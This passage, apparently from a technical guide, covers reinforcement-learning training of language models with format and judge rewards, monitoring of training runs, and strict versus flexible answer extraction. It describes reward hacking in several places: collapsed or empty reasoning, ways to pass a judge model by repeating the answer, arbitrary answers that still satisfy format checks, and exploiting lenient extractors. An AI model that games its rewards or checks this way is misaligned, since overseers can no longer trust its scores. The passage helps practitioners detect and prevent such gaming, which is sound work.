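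Mule and colleagues eventually got coherent reasoning by fine-tuning the model on examples of it before reinforcement learning. The model trained with DAPO kept reasoning and didn't collapse as before. The model trained with Dr. GRPO gave shorter reasoning as training went on, and it often became superficial. For instance, the model would prefer an idea because it was "more recent", although the descriptions contained no dates. Both models scored 71.4%, so the accuracy reward couldn't distinguish good explanations from bad ones.

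**Using a model to judge the reasoning.** This is the only repair here that looks at what the reasoning means. In *SAIL-RL*, the model first states whether a question needs reasoning, then reasons if it does, and then answers. The total reward is

$$R = 0.9\,(R_{\text{judge}} \times R_{\text{think}} \times R_{\text{answer}}) + 0.1\,R_{\text{format}}$$

$R_{\text{judge}}$ is 1 if the decision whether to reason matches that of a judge model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 0 otherwise. $R_{\text{answer}}$ is the accuracy reward. $R_{\text{think}}$ averages three yes-or-no verdicts on whether the logic is sound, whether the image, the question or general knowledge supports the claims, and whether the answer follows from the reasoning.

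When the scores are multiplied, a right answer can't make up for worthless reasoning. If $R_{\text{think}}$ is 0, a right answer with a correct decision to reason earns nothing, whereas averaging the three scores would give it two thirds of the maximum. Shu and colleagues found that training with the product instead of the average raised scores on all three benchmarks they tested, by 2.3 to 3.3 points. Compared with a run that used only the answer reward, adding $R_{\text{think}}$ raised scores on four reasoning benchmarks by 1.6 to 3.2 points.

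Shu and colleagues describe the product as a strict gate that gives no credit if any part fails, but $R_{\text{think}}$ is an average, so an otherwise perfect response scores 1.0 with three favourable verdicts, 0.7 with two, 0.4 with one and 0.1 with none. They expect empty reasoning to get no favourable verdicts. However, in their published instructions they instruct the judge to pass the factual check if every claim has support. Empty reasoning makes no claims, so it could pass that check.

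A model could pass the check more effectively by stating the answer in the think section and repeating it in the answer section. If the answer is right, the factual claim has support, the answer agrees with the reasoning, and the judge has no faulty step to find. The team removed examples with too much overlap between reasoning and answer from its fine-tuning data, but the reward doesn't test for this overlap. The judge's instructions make this weakness plausible, but the team did not observe it. Adding a fourth question about whether the reasoning contains the steps needed to reach the answer would address it.

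The format term also remains outside the product, so a wrong answer in the right format still earns 0.1. Normalisation can amplify this reward when every product in a group is 0.

The evidence that the judge improved the reasoning itself is encouraging but not independent. Scores for logic, factual support and consistency all rose during training, while consistency fell late in the answer-only run as the reasoning and answers diverged. If the same judge supplied both the rewards and these measurements, a model that had learned to exploit it would produce similar curves. Replacing Gemini with GPT-5 or a smaller open model changed benchmark scores by at most 1.2 points, which shows that the method doesn't need one particular judge but doesn't show that the judges are hard to exploit.

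Judging also takes a lot of compute. Shu and colleagues trained on 70,000 problems for three epochs with five rollouts each, or about 1.05 million responses. With a separate call for each of the four instructions, that comes to 4.2 million calls. Using code to reject empty or copied reasoning, and sending only a sample of the remaining responses to the judge, would reduce this. For a task like predicting which research idea will win, where direct answers score at least as well, dropping the think tags avoids the problem of empty reasoning altogether if no one will read the reasoning.

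## Watching the run and judging the result

No format check catches every empty or padded response, so the run still needs monitoring. Tracking the total reward is not enough, because it combines accuracy with format and can rise while the model gets worse at the task.

### Why a rising total is ambiguous

If the total reward is the unweighted sum of the accuracy and format rewards, each 0 or 1, two very different runs could produce the same curve, with the average total rising from 0.5 to 1.0.

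| | Accuracy | Format compliance | Average total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both runs, start | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Run A, end | 0.05 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Run B, end | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Run A's accuracy has fallen by five sixths. With a format weight of *w* and an average total of *T*, accuracy could be as low as *T* − *w*. If format and correctness have equal weights (*w* = 1), a total of 1.0 is consistent with any accuracy from 0 to 1. The total is much more useful at a format weight of 0.1, where a total of 0.5 means accuracy is between 0.4 and 0.5.

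Run A is invented, but the format-only run on GSM8K described earlier came close to it. That run's accuracy and compliance summed to 0.67 at the start and 1.03 at the end, even though the model lost nearly all of its accuracy. According to *What Broke & Why*, a format reward of 1.0 with an accuracy of zero is the most common puzzle in the community threads it reviewed, and users tend to suspect a bug.

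Plotting each reward separately makes even a successful run easier to interpret. *Unlocking Zero-Shot Geospatial Reasoning via Indirect Rewards* (2025) does this. The total reward rose quickly, levelled off, climbed again and reached a plateau. The paper links the early peak to an "aha-moment" in which the model begins to combine spatial clues. But format compliance also rose sharply early on, while accuracy kept rising until near the end, so part of the first jump in total reward probably came from the model learning to use the required tags.

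### What to record

TRL logs much of this automatically. Hugging Face's documentation lists the mean and standard deviation of each reward function, the share of truncated responses, the average length of all responses, and the average length of those that finished. If the average for all responses grows but the average for finished ones doesn't, the growth comes from truncated responses.

Logging reasoning length, empty reasoning and accuracy under flexible extraction takes a few lines of code. An easy way is to write each as an extra reward function with a weight of 0, so that TRL logs its average without training on it. A low percentile of reasoning length is worth saving too, because an average of 200 tokens can mean that every response has about 200, or that half have 400 and the rest have none.

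Response length can reveal a failure that doesn't appear in any reward curve. In the nine-token collapse described earlier, the reward recovered to about its old level even though the model had stopped reasoning.

The share of groups whose answers differ only in format must also be calculated separately. TRL reports the fraction of samples whose group has no variation in *total* reward, which excludes groups of wrong answers with mixed formatting. If 30% of groups contain both right and wrong answers, 60% have answers that differ only in format, and 10% have no differences at all, TRL would report 10%. That looks healthy, but only 30% of the groups provide any training signal about correctness.

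*What Broke & Why* describes a 32-billion-parameter model trained on hard competition maths without a format reward. The reward and loss were both exactly 0 in about 70% of steps. The team nearly stopped the run, then noticed that the average reward in the remaining steps was 0.48. A format reward would have made many of the zero-reward steps look active, as long as the layout still varied.

| Pattern | Likely meaning | What to check |
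|---|---|---|
| Format rises, flexible accuracy falls | Quick answers are replacing reasoning | Reasoning length and a sample of responses |
| Strict accuracy rises, flexible accuracy stays flat | The model is moving answers it already had into the tags | Whether anything else has improved |
| Format stays at exactly 0 | A fault in the check or the chat template, or a format the model never produces | Handwritten responses that should pass |
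| Reasoning shrinks while answers grow | Reasoning has moved outside its tags | Text after the closing think tag |
| Format falls as truncation rises | Responses are running out of room | The length limit |
| Most groups differ only in format | Most updates concern layout | Problem difficulty and the rule for combining rewards |

These are first guesses, and reading 20 or 30 responses usually confirms them or rules them out faster than plotting another curve. Saving a fixed sample of full responses at regular steps also lets you rescore them later with a different extractor.

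### When compliance nears 100%

When nearly all responses follow the format, the format reward affects only the groups that contain a format failure. At 99% compliance, about 8% of groups of eight contain one, so keeping the reward usually does little harm.

The type of format failure that remains matters more than the number of failures. If the remaining failures are simple omissions of a tag, the format reward is useful for preventing relapse. If they are long attempts at hard problems that ran out of tokens, the reward pushes the model towards shorter reasoning, and it is better to raise the length limit or have TRL exclude truncated responses from the loss.

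*Format Reward Function in GRPO Training Doesn't Stabilise*, a post on Hugging Face's forum, describes a typical plateau in which the format reward for a small Qwen model rose quickly and then stuck at about 0.96. The user suspected that whenever every response in a group passes, the penalty for drifting from the reference model pulls the model back toward its old habits. That is possible, but TRL now leaves this penalty out by default, so the theory applies only if the user switched it on. The run also used four rollouts per problem, so at 96% compliance about 15% of groups would still contain a failure to learn from. Truncation or sampling randomness could explain the plateau equally well.

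**Removing the reward.** The *Video-ToC* ablation described earlier is the best evidence that removing the format reward can be safe, in a model that had already learned the format in fine-tuning. In *MEM1* (2025), which trains agents to carry a compact memory through long tasks, adding a format reward made training converge faster but gave an exact-match score of 0.466 on two-part questions, compared with 0.709 for a reward based only on the outcome. Responses were also shorter with the format reward. However, a tagging mistake in *MEM1* ended the turn and lost the agent a point, which is much harsher than missing a small bonus.

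The evidence for keeping the format reward comes mostly from tasks in which a program depends on the output's structure. In *Agent World Model* (2026), tool-calling agents soon made few format errors when each step had a format reward. Without one, the error rate was still above 20% after 50 training steps, and task completion levelled off below 40%. The reward also cut the average rollout time by about 27%. In *Think Twice* (2025), which trains models to judge responses, removing the format check let the model skip its reasoning and give only the verdict.

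Lowering the format reward's weight has the least support. The weight cancels out on unsolved problems under ordinary GRPO, so lowering it makes more sense with Dr. GRPO or GDPO.

All of these comparisons use runs trained with or without the format reward from the start, so they don't show whether it can be removed once the model has learned the format. The model may keep using the format without the reward. A practical test is to continue training from the same checkpoint with and without the reward for 50 to 100 steps. If compliance holds without it and accuracy is no worse, the reward can be removed. If there is no time for the test, keeping the reward is safer unless the remaining failures are mostly truncated reasoning.

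### Scoring both models twice

A trained model's score means little without the starting model's score under the same prompt, token limit and extractor. Scoring both models with strict and flexible extraction then separates better placement of answers from better answers. If *S* is strict accuracy, *L* is flexible accuracy, and 0 and 1 mark the starting and trained models, then

$$S_1 - S_0 = (L_1 - L_0) + \big[(L_0 - S_0) - (L_1 - S_1)\big]$$

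The first part on the right is the gain under flexible extraction. The bracketed part is how much the gap between the two extractors shrank, and is what to report as a format gain.

*Learned Reporting Preferences in RLVR Can Conflict with the Current Request* (Chang, Zhang and Wu, 2026) applied this accounting to four instruction-tuned models, each trained for 100 GRPO steps on GSM8K with the answer required after four hash marks. The strict extractor reads the first number after the marks, and the flexible one falls back on the last number in the response. All figures are percentages or percentage points.

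| Model | Strict, before | Strict, after | Reduction in gap | Flexible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 11.1 | 75.4 | 59.7 | 4.6 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 10.2 | 41.5 | 26.2 | 5.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77.7 | 91.6 | 14.1 | −0.2 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 65.6 | 85.4 | 15.8 | 4.1 |

A report that gave only strict scores would show a gain of 64 points for the smallest model, about 60 of which came from closing the gap between strict and flexible scores. The strict gain also depends on the prompt. When Chang and colleagues rephrased the instruction, the untrained Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 54.4% under strict extraction, and the strict gain shrank to 20.1 points. The flexible gain hardly changed, at 3.9 points.

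Human annotators judged 625 responses from three of the experiments, and their judgments confirm that strict scoring exaggerated the gains. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, they put the gain in correct answers at 2.1 to 4.8 points, depending on how the unclear cases are resolved. But with sampling error included, the interval runs from −27 to +30 points, so the labels are not enough to tell whether the model improved.

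Longer training can also raise flexible accuracy. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, tracked strict accuracy, flexible accuracy and tag use in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. A short run mainly increased tag use and strict accuracy. When they continued training for 2,000 steps, flexible accuracy rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, strict accuracy also reached 40.8%, and 98.3% of responses had the tags. Once the two scores are equal, strict accuracy can rise further only if flexible accuracy rises too.

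### Errors in the extractors themselves

Flexible extraction also causes errors. *What Broke & Why* describes an evaluation that cut Qwen3's responses off at 512 tokens, before it had finished thinking, and then took a number from the unfinished working as the answer, which made the model look broken. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, thinking switched off and only boxed answers accepted, the trained model scored 90.5% and its starting model 89.5%. That is a difference of two answers out of 200, well within the noise.

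The book recommends strict extraction that never guesses. This is good advice for a reward, since a model can learn to exploit a generous extractor. Evaluation also needs a second score from a flexible extractor, because strict extraction alone can't separate wrong answers from correct answers in the wrong format. A sensible flexible extractor looks for a stated answer, such as a number after "the answer is", and counts a response as wrong if it finds none.

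The choice of extractor can determine whether a model appears to have improved at all. Lyu scored the same answers to ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, with several public extractors. The measured change from reinforcement learning was a gain of 30.6 points with two extractors that read only the box, a gain of 1.0 with one that also read letters in the text, and a loss of 1.8 with one that looked for an "Answer:" line. Lyu recommends naming the extractor beside every result and reporting how often it finds an answer in the starting model's output.

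Comparing scores measured with different answer formats can also hide progress. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026) warn in *R3L* that their trained models' scores with think and answer tags can fall below the scores developers published for the untrained models with boxed answers. Using those published scores as a baseline would then make useful training look harmful.

Some failures appear only when the evaluation asks for a format other than the one used in training. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B put a number after four hash marks in 95% of responses when asked to. Chang and colleagues then trained it with boxed answers, using five random seeds. In four of the runs, compliance with the hash-mark request fell by 35 to 74 percentage points, mostly because the model kept using boxes. In the fifth, it rose by 2.5 points. Accuracy measured with a parser that reads either format barely showed the problem.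 If users will ask for other formats, the test set should include a few that training never rewarded.

### A search over reward functions

*Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning*, published in May 2026, shows how a second extractor can change a conclusion. The language model Kimi K2 wrote 50 reward functions over five rounds, using the ranked results of earlier rounds. The team tested each function by training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct for 500 GRPO steps on GSM8K. Three fixed rewards, two for the tags and one for the answer, were active throughout.

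The team then combined the best functions into sets. The table shows accuracy on the 1,319 test questions, with differences calculated before rounding.

| Functions added to the fixed rewards | Strict | Flexible | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five, one from each round | 0.660 | 0.673 | +0.012 |
| The five best | 0.651 | 0.672 | +0.020 |
| The three best | 0.585 | 0.677 | +0.092 |

The three-function set was clearly worse than the larger sets under strict extraction but statistically level with them under flexible extraction. Flexible extraction added 0.092 to its score, compared with 0.012 to 0.020 for the five largest sets, which had five to ten functions each. The extra functions had therefore mainly taught the model to put its answer inside the solution tags.

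The search ranked functions by F1, which the paper describes as a balance between correctness and format compliance. Under the paper's definitions, F1 equals 2*A* / (1 + *A*), where *A* is strict accuracy. An accuracy of 0.660 gives an F1 of 0.795, as reported. Because F1 rises whenever *A* does, ranking by F1 is the same as ranking by strict accuracy, and a function could rank well by improving tag placement alone.

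The paper gives no flexible-extraction score for the untrained model or for the run with only the fixed rewards, which reached 0.438 under strict extraction. We therefore can't tell how much of the gain from 0.438 to 0.660 came from better formatting and how much from better reasoning. The comparison with other models is also unreliable. The paper puts Qwen3-4B at 63.4% on GSM8K, below its own trained model, whereas *What Broke & Why* measured 81.7% for Qwen3-4B before any training. The two set-ups evidently differ, which is why a baseline needs to be scored with the same script as the trained model.

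The best single reward function gave 3 points for at least three lines of reasoning, whatever they contained. A model could easily earn these points by padding, so the team examined the trained model's output. It wrote 6.13 lines on average, about twice the threshold. Correct responses averaged 6.47 lines and incorrect ones 5.51. Arithmetic appeared in 63% of the lines in correct responses and 51% of the lines in incorrect ones. The team concluded that the model was not padding with empty lines.

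That conclusion is correct but weak, because the function ignored blank lines, so padding with them would have added no reward. The arithmetic figures are better evidence that the lines had some use. A stronger audit would compare those figures with the starting model's output. If the line count rose without a matching rise in arithmetic, that would suggest the extra lines were filler.

One failed reward function gave 5 points for a correct answer with no more than 30 words of reasoning, and less for longer correct responses. The model learned to write almost no reasoning, followed by an arbitrary number, even though only correct answers earned the bonus. The extractor found an answer in 99.3% of responses, so the run would have looked almost perfect on a dashboard showing only format compliance, but 1,270 of the 1,319 answers were wrong. Another failed function deducted a point whenever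 the right answer appeared in the reasoning, to discourage copying. The model learned to avoid the right number while reasoning and then guess, and its accuracy fell to 5.5%.

The team also retrained its best set with two more random seeds, and strict accuracy ranged from 0.627 to 0.660. This spread is larger than the differences among the five largest sets, so one run per set isn't enough to rank them.

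### Checklist

- Plot accuracy and format separately, and add flexible accuracy on a fixed test set.
- Record reasoning length, the share of near-empty reasoning and the share of truncated responses.
- Count the groups in which format varies but accuracy doesn't.
- Read a sample of responses at regular intervals, and save them for rescoring.
- When compliance levels off, look at the remaining failures before changing the reward.
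- Score the starting and trained models with the same prompt, token limit and two extractors.
- Report the flexible gain and the format gain as separate numbers, and name the extractors.
- Test at least one format that training did not reward.
- Repeat the run with another seed before relying on a difference of a few points.
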